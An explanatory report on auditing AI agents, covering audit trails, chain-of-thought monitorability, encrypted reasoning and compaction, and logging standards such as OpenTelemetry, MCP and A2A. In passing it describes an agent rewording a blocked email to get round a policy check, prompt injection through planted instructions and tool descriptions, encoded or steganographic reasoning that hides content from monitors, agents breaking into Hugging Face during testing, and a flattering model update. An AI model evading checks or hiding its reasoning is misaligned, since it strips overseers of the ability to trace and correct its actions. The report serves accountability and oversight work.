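# Auditing AI systems whose reasoning, messages and actions are hard to read

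## What an audit trail is and how an AI system can break it

An audit trail is the set of records from which someone can later establish what a system did, in what order, on what information and why. Banks and computer networks kept such records long before they used AI. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, but an *audit trail* as a record sufficient to reconstruct the events that led to a result from beginning to end, which many logs are not. For language models, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says the trail should link technical decisions to the owners, approvals and waivers behind them. It also says the trail should work when each party holds only part of it, because no single organisation controls a model's whole life cycle.

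Audit trails are harder to rely on for AI systems. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance what each step does, so a log entry means the same thing every time. A system built on a language model works out its steps as it runs, and some of the information passed between steps is in a form that nobody can read directly. This has been a practical problem since at least July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. European law will also require records, starting in December 2027 for one group of high-risk uses. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relevant article of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording of events without specifying which records would settle a given claim.

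### How a model writes and how it acts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's. The top layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. To avoid repeating work, a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all leading models) stores some of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens, known as keys and values, in the KV cache.

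People can read a model's tokens but not its activations, where a lot of the computing happens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this unreadable computing by its "opaque serial depth". This is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a system can run between one readable point and the next. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

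A single pass allows many steps, but the number is finite, and this limit makes written reasoning informative. Within a pass, information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the model can carry a late result back to the lower layers only by writing it as a token. When a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model therefore has to use its own text as working memory. This text, which a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers, is the chain of thought. The Poggio Lab at MIT describes accuracy in mathematics rising from around 20% to over 80% when a model wrote out its steps. Korbak and colleagues caution that on a hard enough task some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but other relevant reasoning may not, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that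 a person can understand the part that does.

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that makes it an agent. It feeds the model its context, detects tool calls in its output (structured requests such as "send this email" or "run this code"), carries them out, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. It also stores the transcript, the sequence of inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the harness as the place where audit evidence is created or lost.

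Even a full transcript can differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by telling the user it has booked a flight. To find out whether it did, someone has to check the booking database for the reservation.

### Catching a problem and explaining it

Records of this kind serve two purposes. The first is monitoring. A monitor, which may be a person or a program, reads an agent's records and flags suspicious behaviour, ideally before the agent sends an email or moves money. It therefore has to work quickly and from an unfinished record. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor that raises many false alarms can be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

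*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's agent reads customer records and emails someone outside the company. The next day, the recipient reports that the message contained information it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether any rule was broken and who or what was responsible, and its answer has to hold up if someone disputes it. An investigator working after the event has more time than the monitor did, but cannot add data that the system never captured or protect the record against changes that someone may already have made.

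A system can support live oversight but not later investigation, or the reverse. Nian and colleagues describe two tools, AgentSpec and AGrail, that check an agent's actions live but hold the history of the run only in memory, so they can stop a bad email but leave no lasting record to study later. An exhaustive log that nobody reads until someone complains can help explain what happened, but it can't prevent it. A checkpoint can serve both purposes if it inspects each action before it runs and writes a signed record of what it allowed or blocked.

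Investigators also need material that is rarely public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Existing incident databases rely largely on public reports, which omit sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history.

### Four tests of a record

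An audit record needs four properties, and having three of them does not guarantee the fourth. It is complete if it contains every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct each one. It is authentic if a reader can establish who wrote the entries and that nobody has changed them since. It is readable if a person can understand the entries without special decoding. It is explanatory if it shows why the system acted as well as what it did.

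An audit trail must first be complete. In one of Nian and colleagues' variations on the email case, a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt. The agent then changed the wording, tried again and got a person's approval. If the log contained only the second attempt, every entry could be genuine, signed, in plain English and accompanied by a reason, and the auditor still could not tell a clean run from a successful attempt to get round the rules. Smaller gaps cause similar problems. For example, a log may record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the answer. If a rule depends on a field that the log never stores, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. Signatures do not solve this because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, no field can reveal an event that was never recorded.

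A record can be thorough and clear but still fail on authenticity if it sits in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit. Even if nobody has edited it, the auditor cannot show that, and the other side in a dispute has no reason to accept the record. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, entries chained together so that changing one breaks the links after it, and digital signatures that an outsider can check.

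An audit trail can be complete but unreadable. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes the AI company Anthropic's account of training two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company found illegible reasoning in a few training environments during long runs, though little sign of deception. Such a chain of thought might contain the real reason for an action, in a properly signed file, and still be useless to the reader.

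The last failure is probably the most common, because it is what ordinary event logging produces. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that tools that show every event leave reviewers to work out which events mattered for a particular conclusion. This is hard even for software built to do it. On a benchmark of failure logs from groups of agents, the best of three early automated methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), on the security of agents that use tools, notes that without a trace of how the agent decided, a prompt injection attack (instructions that someone plants in material the agent reads) looks much like the agent's own mistake. This matters in practice because the two need different fixes.

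Guidance has started to ask for audit trails that record why a system acted. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes that an audit trail link each action to the request that triggered it and the reasoning behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Both proposals assume that the system puts such reasoning into words and that the words state what actually caused the action. The second property, faithfulness, needs separate testing.

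Nian and colleagues propose five conditions that overlap with these four tests and also cover whether a rule can be checked and whether responsibility can be traced. Unlike these tests, they treat readability as largely a matter of whether the required fields survive for each action, and they audit actions rather than the model's internal states. That seems right for a database query, since anyone who has the query can read it. It works less well for a KV cache, which a reader may be unable to interpret even if every byte survives.

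### One wrong payment, three systems

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. An invoice for €12,400 arrives by email, the agent pays it, and a week later the supplier asks where the money is. The company's rules require that payments go to the account in its supplier register and that a person approve each one. The bank's statement shows that this payment went to a different account, the one given in the email. The company can be sure of that however the agent works, but what else it can find out depends on the agent's design, as three versions of the agent show.

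In version (a), the agent reasons in text and the harness logs every tool call with its arguments and results. In version (b), the agent writes a script that reads a folder of invoices and pays them all. The harness logs only the call to run the script and the script's last line of output, "14 invoices paid". In version (c), one agent reads the email and the register, then hands its KV cache to a second agent, which makes the payment through a logged call. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that when both agents share a model architecture, the second can attend to the first one's stored keys and values as if it had processed the text itself.

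| The auditor asks | (a) Text and logged calls | (b) The agent's own script | (c) A received KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the account number come from? | The email: the number appears there and again in the payment call | Whatever source the code reads, if the company kept the code and the invoice file | Probably the email, if the first agent's inputs survive and the numbers match |
| Did the agent check the register? | The transcript contains the look-up or it does not | The code may contain a check; only a log from inside the script shows whether it ran for this invoice | The first agent's transcript shows its look-up, but not whether the result influenced the second agent |
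| Did a person approve the payment? | The approval system's own log settles it | The same log, though the approval may cover running the script and not each payment | The approval system's own log settles it |
| Why this account? | A stated reason, which still needs testing | A reason for the script's design, at best | Whatever the second agent wrote, without the material it drew on |

The approval row relies on a log that the agent does not write. A case constructed by Zhao and colleagues shows why this matters. The agent's log records that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions holds no permission covering it. If that server's log is complete, one such email is enough to contradict the firm's claim that a person approves every external message.

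Better logging would fix most of version (b). The payment service could record each call with its arguments, and the company could keep the script together with the files it read. Version (c) is harder to fix. The company can store and sign the cache, which makes the record more complete and protects it from later changes, but the auditor still cannot tell by reading it whether it carried a planted instruction or a simple misjudgement. Someone could also tamper with the cache between sender and receiver. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to authenticate it, and says that the concurrent work it reviews on this kind of handoff does not deal with such tampering.

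### Withheld, hard to interpret, or never text

The cache in version (c) is an opaque intermediate representation, which is anything that carries information between the steps of an AI system's work and that a person cannot read without a decoder or missing context. The script's one-line output in version (b) is also one, since "14 invoices paid" means little without the invoices. Whether a representation is opaque depends on who is reading it. Opacity has at least three sources, which need different remedies.

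Sometimes readable text exists, but the person who needs it does not have it. Giving that person access solves the problem and does not necessarily require publishing the text. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend that developers publish raw chains of thought, arguing that outside pressure would push developers to sanitise the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues share this worry but make no recommendation. Ezell and colleagues suggest a middle course that suits auditors: developers keep the sensitive records and give them to incident investigators on request.

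In other cases the auditor has the full text but cannot understand it. Schulz (2025) calls this encoded reasoning and divides it into linguistic drift, where wording moves away from ordinary usage; steganography, where innocent-looking text hides a message; and alien reasoning, which takes steps a person cannot follow. More access does not help here. A way to decode the text might help, as might training that does not push the model away from ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues list heavier reinforcement learning on final answers and rewards for shorter reasoning among the pressures that could make a chain of thought less informative.

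Some content was never text. The forum post *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* reserves the word "neuralese" for long reasoning in activations that feed back into the model, and criticizes its use for strange language in tokens. The distinction matters in practice because if the company in version (c) demanded the second agent's raw chain of thought, it would receive everything that agent wrote but not what the first agent passed on.

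Auditors can test the influence of such content without reading it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) replaces the sender's part of a cache with one from an unrelated example and checks whether the receiver behaves differently. Another option is to decide beforehand how much a system may communicate or store memories in this form. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to disclose whether their agents do either.

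Readers can't always tell the last two kinds apart. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard based on a model's history. The model's output counts as text if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, and if nobody has since added outputs from outside that material or modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data. A chain of thought that ordinary reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish passes this standard, but fluent English sentences fail it if a developer has strongly optimised them to encode another model's activations. The standard is deliberately permissive so that people can use it to judge a design before training starts. Passing shows that a system's reasoning began as human language, but an auditor still needs to check whether anyone can read it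 now.

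## Listing the channels an AI system uses and who can read them

An agent may keep its tool calls in plain text and its reasoning in a form that only the model's provider can read, so an auditor has to check separately who can read each channel. The auditor first lists every channel through which information enters the system, moves between its steps or leaves it. For each one, the auditor records what form the information takes, who holds a copy they can read, and how long they keep it.

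The auditor can start with the harness, because it assembles what the model receives. For one model call, they list everything that went in: the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, the tool descriptions, the results of earlier calls, and anything carried over from previous steps. They then list everything that came out. The list also includes any KV cache from another model, the scripts the agent writes, and the screens it operates. Action logs tend to miss some of what the agent does through scripts and screens. Some channels are easy to miss because the provider alters the conversation on its own servers after the harness sends it.

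### What providers keep back

Most companies use a leading model through its provider's API, which lets their software send requests and get responses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw chain of thought of the models they host this way.

OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens and reports how many the model used, but its API does not return their text. Customers get a summary only if they ask for one. The reasoning itself stays in an opaque "item" that the customer's software refers to or sends back with the next request, so that the model can continue from it. If OpenAI is not storing the conversation, the item the customer receives contains the reasoning tokens in encrypted form.

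Claude works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, each block of reasoning has a "signature" field with an encrypted copy of the full text, and a second field that holds at most a summary and is empty by default on the newest models. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature for every step of thought and an optional summary. The summary may be missing where the model reasoned with image latents (internal representations of pictures), which suggests some of the hidden content was never text. In all three cases, the customer can read any summary, but only the provider can read the full reasoning.

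According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries. Companies can still get raw reasoning from open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on for OpenAI's open-weight models, and adds that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

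Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores nothing after it responds. The customer may then have the only copy of the encrypted reasoning, which only the provider can decrypt, so an investigator would need both the customer's copy and the provider's key to read it.

### What a summary leaves out

A separate model summarises Claude's reasoning, and the model that did the thinking never sees the summaries. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas but gives no error rate. An auditor often needs a detail, such as whether the agent in the supplier payment case noticed that the account number in the email differed from the one in the register. That might be one sentence among thousands of tokens, and a summary could fairly reduce it to "checked the invoice details". A fluent summary would also hide that the original was illegible, as some of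 Anthropic's models' reasoning was during training. Customers can compare the number of reasoning tokens billed with the length of the summary to see how much the summariser condensed, but this doesn't show what it left out.

Summaries can also be missing where an auditor wants them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff called missing summaries "known and expected" for the older o3 model under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. According to the reply, OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models. It is still worth checking that summaries exist for the calls that matter.

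Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. If the customer turns on reasoning summaries, the updates arrive in the same kind of block and look no different, so an auditor could mistake a status message for the model's reasoning. The auditor can't reliably avoid this by asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, because several Claude models may refuse the request as an attempt at "reasoning extraction".

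Even a partial record of reasoning is useful when read alongside the actions. Staff at ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC benchmarks, reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both models had scored below 1%, and the scores alone would have shown only that they failed.

### Old reasoning behind new actions

By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use any available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, whereas older models used only the current turn's. An action may therefore depend on encrypted reasoning that the model produced days earlier.

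Providers can also drop earlier reasoning. OpenAI drops reasoning items when a customer switches to another model family or a less capable model and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, when someone edits the earlier conversation. With Anthropic's models, switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the earlier reasoning without an error message. OpenAI's responses include fields that show which items it removed and whether the model could use earlier turns, and logging them takes little effort. The field for reasoning effort is less reliable. If the harness changes the effort partway through a conversation, the response still shows the original setting, so the harness has to log the change itself.

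An investigator could in principle use these checks to test whether a stored conversation has been altered, by sending it back and seeing whether its encrypted blocks pass. Neither company advertises this use. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a block of reasoning are still the ones the model saw. OpenAI's version would catch a rewritten tool result, but deleting whole items does not by itself trigger it, so a pass is better evidence that nobody changed the entries than that the log is complete.

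### When a short state replaces a long history

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks fill it. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with something shorter. In Anthropic's version, Claude writes a summary on the server, and the customer can read it. *Compaction*, Anthropic's guide to an earlier release of the feature, includes a default prompt with instructions for Claude to write down anything helpful because the raw history "may not be accessible" later.

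OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item, which it calls opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable". According to an older passage of its documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, users' messages stay word for word, while the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning go into the encrypted item. The item can also contain descriptions of tools that a developer added during the conversation, so someone who reads only the latest request may not know which tools the agent had.

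A readable summary can still omit evidence. In *Automatic context compaction*, an Anthropic tutorial, Navid (2025) runs a customer-service agent through five support tickets and compacts the conversation twice, with the threshold set low for the demonstration. The first summary gives the tracking number that John Williams reported as invalid and notes that the draft reply promised the logistics team would verify it. The second summary omits both the number and the promise, and keeps only the agent's own judgement that the "draft made no unsupported claims". If Mr Williams wrote back at that point, the agent would not know what it had promised him unless it looked up the ticket again.

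Older text may be missing when an investigator looks for it. OpenAI suggests that customers drop everything before the latest compaction item to speed up requests. This is sensible for running an agent, but it destroys the record if nobody has archived the history first. Even when the text survives, it can mislead the investigator. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results on the server before the prompt reaches Claude, and notes that the customer's application keeps the full, unmodified conversation. The log then contains a document that the model could no longer see when it acted, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

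To work out what the model received, an investigator needs to know when each compaction happened and what replaced the history. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs in which people use them, has added a way to report compaction. In the proposal, benbrandt explains that some agent software reveals only that compaction started and finished, or returns an encrypted result. Even when there is a summary to display, it may leave out developer instructions and other material that the model receives.

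According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, customers can control some of what is lost by keeping recent turns word for word or writing their own instructions for the summary. The shop in Navid's example could require every summary to include tracking numbers and promises made to its shoppers.

### Why customers use state they cannot read

A customer could avoid opaque state by carrying forward only text, but performance might suffer. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a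 harness, not the model* reports that, on the games solved with both harnesses, the second setup used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast.

The second harness preserves what ARC Prize calls "opaque reasoning state" between requests and compacts long conversations. Customers can't read the reasoning or the compacted state. OpenAI can presumably read the reasoning, since it produces summaries of it, but the form of the compacted state is less clear. The older documentation says that it preserves the model's "latent understanding", which could mean encrypted prose or something that was never text. The difference doesn't matter to customers, who can't read it either way, but it could determine whether decryption would help an investigator who has OpenAI's cooperation.

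The 37-point gap does not show that opacity itself improves performance, because the two harnesses differ in how much history they carry forward as well as in who can read it. TNW also reports a score of 96.7% using OpenAI's context management with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably comes from something else, such as keeping more of the history. According to OpenAI's current documentation, GPT-6 Astra rejects this setting, so customers may be unable to repeat the test. OpenAI's earlier *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol to retained reasoning and compaction together, so it does not separate the causes either.

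Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness and 30.16% without it, but the claim is unverified. Even if it is right, it would not prove that readable state works as well as encrypted state, because Opus 5 keeps its encrypted reasoning from earlier turns by default. A better test would give a model the same history and reasoning once in encrypted form and once as plain text, but customers can't run it on these models because they never receive the plain text. Whatever the source of the gain, customers have good reason to switch on the provider's context management, and their auditors have to plan for that.

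### The case for withholding, and against it

The providers say they withhold raw reasoning mainly to prevent copying and for safety. OpenAI describes its removal of reasoning items as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of another model on a model's outputs. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for o3 and o4-mini, says that users see reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, and it encrypts some passages separately when it redacts them for safety. Unfiltered reasoning may include material that a provider would not allow in an answer. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that publishing raw reasoning would push developers to sanitise it.

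Customers object that they have to answer for an agent whose reasoning they cannot inspect. The user 0o_MrPatrick_o0 searched the session logs on their own computer for the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature with no text, as described in *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*. The complaint has some force, because customers who don't open a file labelled "thinking" on their own disk could mistake it for evidence of the model's reasoning.

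Both of the providers' reasons are much stronger against giving raw text to every customer than against showing one run to an investigator. A competitor would learn little from a single transcript, and the investigator could be bound by a confidentiality agreement, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for incident records generally.

### An inventory for a small customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop uses the agent from Navid's tutorial, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with default settings. The agent classifies each ticket, searches a knowledge base, sets a priority, routes the ticket to a team, drafts a reply and marks the ticket complete. An employee edits the draft and sends it. The shop keeps tickets and sent emails for two years. Each evening, the shop saves a copy of the current state of the agent's conversation, and it deletes each copy after 30 days. An administrator can edit all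 these records.

| Channel | Form, holder and period | Complete? | Authentic? | Readable? | Explanatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's ticket | Text; shop, two years | Yes | No: editable | Yes | Partly: shows the request |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Text; shop, current version only | No: older versions lost | No: editable | Yes | Partly: shows what the shop asked for |
| Model's reasoning | Encrypted; shop holds the blocks, 30 days | No: only since the last compaction | Partly: only Anthropic can check | No | Unknown |
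| Knowledge-base searches and results | Text; shop, 30 days | No: only since the last compaction | No: editable | Yes | Partly: shows what the agent read |
| Category, priority and team | Ticket fields; shop, two years | Partly: final values only | No: editable | Yes | No |
| Compaction summary | Text; shop, 30 days | No: only the latest | No: editable | Yes | Partly: shows what the agent had left to work from |
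| Reply to the customer | Text; shop, two years | Partly: sent version only | No: editable | Yes | No |

The largest gap comes from the nightly save. Each compaction replaces the conversation, so the file holds only the last summary and whatever followed it, and the morning's searches are gone by evening. The shop can fix this by writing every message and summary to a separate log as it arrives. The 30-day limit creates another gap. If a customer complains after six weeks, the shop still has the reply but has deleted everything that would explain it. The limit should cover the period in which complaints arrive and meet any legal minimum.

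The shop keeps only the sent version of the reply, so if it contained a false promise, the shop could not tell whether the agent or the employee wrote that promise. The shop should also keep the draft, save a dated copy of the instructions whenever they change, and store its logs where the administrator cannot alter them.

The reasoning row is the hardest to improve. The shop can turn on readable summaries and archive the encrypted blocks, but it would need Anthropic's help to read the blocks. Before relying on the agent, the shop should ask whether Anthropic would decrypt them after an incident, and for how long that would remain possible.

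## Logging tool calls so that actions can be traced

Even when a provider withholds a model's reasoning, the company using the model can record its tool calls, because the harness needs each tool's name and arguments to carry out the call. It is harder to record enough detail, to combine records from several programs, and to capture what the agent does through scripts and screens, where one log entry can cover hundreds of actions.

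### A record of one payment

This example returns to the €12,400 supplier payment, in the version where the agent reasons in text and the harness logs each call. This time, a finance assistant reads the invoices and passes each one to a second agent, which pays it. A useful record of the payment call could look like this, with the full account number in place of its last four digits.

| Field | Sample entry | What it helps establish |
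|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 4 | Whether any entries are missing |
| Time | Sent October 5, 2026, 09:14:07.212 UTC; answered 09:14:07.951 | The order of events |
| Agent | payments-agent, version 3.2, instance 7f1c | Which software acted |
| Session | conv-5581 | Which conversation the call belongs to |
| Trace and parent call | Trace 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c; this call b7ad6b7169203331; parent call 00f067aa0ba902b7 | What led to the call |
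| Model | Requested: example-model; answered: example-model-2026-09-01 | Which model chose the action |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Versions 41 and 12 | What the developer had told the model |
| Permissions | Read the supplier register; pay up to €15,000 | What the agent was able to do |
| Authority | M. Keller, approval A-2093, for invoice INV-0847 | Who approved this payment |
| Tool and arguments | create_payment: €12,400.00, account ending 9075, invoice INV-0847 | What the agent asked for |
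| Result | Accepted; bank reference P-66120 | What the bank answered, and where to check it |
| Hashes | Previous entry 671; this entry 963 | Whether anyone changed the log later |

The model and instruction versions matter because either can change while the agent's name stays the same. Ezell and colleagues give two examples from 2025. An OpenAI update on April 25 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and in May a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. A log that recorded only "GPT-4o" or "Grok" would not show which version answered. Tool descriptions need version numbers too, because an attacker can hide instructions to the agent in a description.

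Permissions and authority are separate fields because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something nobody asked for. Here the agent's credentials let it pay any supplier up to €15,000, but Ms Keller approved only one invoice. The record should also list permissions the agent never used. Ezell and colleagues name excessive access as a cause of incidents, and an investigator can't detect it from the calls alone.

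The harness should also log calls that fail. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when a rate limit blocks the lookup. If the log held only successful calls, the agent would appear not to have tried the lookup.

The safest method is for the harness to write each record in two steps, logging the arguments before it sends the call and the result afterwards. If it waits for the result before writing anything, a crash after it sends a payment but before the result arrives could leave no record of the payment. With two steps, an investigator would find an entry without a result and know to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

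### What the standards specify

Three standards cover parts of this record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common names for the data that programs record about their own operation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the messages between an agent's software and its tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines messages between agents. Only OpenTelemetry is a format for records, but MCP and A2A affect what information is available to record.

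OpenTelemetry records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that caused it. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model that the software requested and the model that produced the response. For a tool call, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the type of operation, plus the type of error if the call failed. It only recommends recording the tool's name, and it leaves out the arguments and result unless the developer turns them on. The project cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access controls as reasons for this default.

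With those defaults, a log can show that a call happened without showing what it did. The security company Bishop Fox gives the example of an entry containing only the tool name "web_fetch" and the status "invoked". The entry looks the same whether the agent fetched documentation or an attacker tricked it into requesting data from an internal service. Bishop Fox also describes a data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the outbound requests looked routine in the standard audit logs.

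Sometimes the log misses the action altogether. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025), Zack Korman reports that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log did not record the access. Microsoft has since fixed the fault. Auditors can easily adapt his test to other agents by having the agent perform a known action, phrasing the request in several ways, and checking that the log records the action each time.

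OpenTelemetry's fields also don't record authorisation. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that they serve a developer who wants to know which software ran, while an auditor also needs to know who authorised it, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. A company can add its own fields for this, but it can't expect another company's software to interpret them.

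The field names in OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are not yet stable. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. Existing software is supposed to keep using its older version by default, so two parts of one system may use different names for the same field. Each record should therefore include the version it follows. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project now keeps these conventions in a separate repository.

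A tool call in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contains the tool's name and arguments, and the result comes back in a matching message. MCP's *Tools* (2026) advises the agent's software to "log tool usage for audit purposes" but does not specify what the log should contain or how long to keep it. The sender can include its own name and version, but MCP's *Overview* (2026) warns against relying on these self-reported details for security decisions.

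The July 2026 version of MCP also removed sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, so each request has to contain everything the server needs to process it. A server can link several calls by issuing a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. An auditor who finds "add item to basket bsk_a1b2c3" in the log can't tell what was in the basket without the server's data, which may have been deleted when the basket expired.

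A2A messages do not contain the identity of the user or the sending program. Under A2A's 2025 guidance for companies, the receiving server instead checks credentials in the headers of the web request. A company that saves only the body of each message loses the evidence of who sent it. It should record which account the server verified, but not the credential itself, which anyone able to read the log could use. Under the guidance, both sides should log task and session identifiers and keep audit trails of significant events, but neither agent has to explain how it did the work.

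| What the auditor needs | OpenTelemetry | Model Context Protocol | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifier, name and version | Optional name and version, unverified | Credentials in web headers |
| Session | Conversation identifier, where available | None; servers may issue handles | Task and session identifiers |
| Parent call | Part of every span | Optional trace identifiers | Recommended trace headers |
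| Model version | Model requested and model that answered | No field in a tool call | Not covered in the guidance |
| Authority | No field | Rules for access over the web, but no record of who delegated the task | Server checks access; no record format |
| Arguments and result | Off by default | In the messages; logging advised | In the messages; guidance asks for identifiers in logs |

Alan Chan and his co-authors have proposed ways to identify AI agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends logging agents' inputs and outputs and giving agents identifiers, so that a service can tell that it is dealing with an AI agent and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for individual running instances, so that an investigator could separate one faulty session from thousands of others using the same product. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025)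 considers how to link an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it.

An identifier that an agent simply writes into a message is no better than MCP's self-reported name. To be useful as evidence, it has to be tied to a credential that the receiving service can check. Identifiers also create a privacy risk, since services that see the same one could combine what they know about the agent's user. A company could reduce this risk by giving its agent a different identifier for each service and keeping the list that connects them.

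### Joining calls across agents and services

All spans that follow from one request share a trace identifier, and each span also records the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it.

1. The finance assistant receives an invoice, and its harness creates the trace identifier ending 319c.
2. The assistant sends the invoice to the payments agent, in a span with the identifier ending 02b7. The request contains both identifiers.
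3. The payments agent calls the bank in a new span, ending 3331, which records 02b7 as its parent. It passes on the trace identifier and 3331.
4. The bank's software records its own span, with 3331 as the parent.

An investigator can collect all the records with the same trace identifier, then follow the parent records back from the payment to the invoice. If one service drops the identifiers, the trace breaks there and the investigator has to match the remaining records by time or invoice number.

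The Model Context Protocol reserves a field named "traceparent" for this information, and A2A's guidance recommends sending it in web headers. Both use a value with four parts: a format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller may have recorded the trace. The flag exists because many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to diagnose a slow website, but an audit trail for payments has to keep every trace.

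MCP gives each request a number too, but these numbers can't identify calls over the long term. A sender may reuse a number once it has received the response. The agent's software also has to use a new number when it resends a request, whether because the tool asked for more information or because the connection broke before the response arrived. The log could then show two payment calls for one invoice. A payment reference that stays the same across attempts would let the bank reject a duplicate and show the auditor that both entries concern one payment.

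A trace often covers one request, while a conversation can last for days. Programs can use a web standard called Baggage to send extra values alongside the trace identifiers, and software listed on pkg.go.dev uses it to carry the conversation identifier into MCP records. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents that run on Kubernetes, proposes also including the identifier of the user who delegated authority, which would help with the missing authority field. But this value is only the sender's claim, so the receiving service should compare it with the credentials it has verified. The user's identifier may also reach outside suppliers who don't need to know which employee approved a payment.

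Companies should log text messages between agents in the same way as tool calls, with a sender, a recipient, a time, a parent and the exact text. If the payments agent used the wrong account, the auditor needs to know whether the finance assistant's message already contained it. Saving the exact text preserves any improvised shorthand so that someone can try to decode it later. Companies should also save any files that a message links to, because their contents may change.

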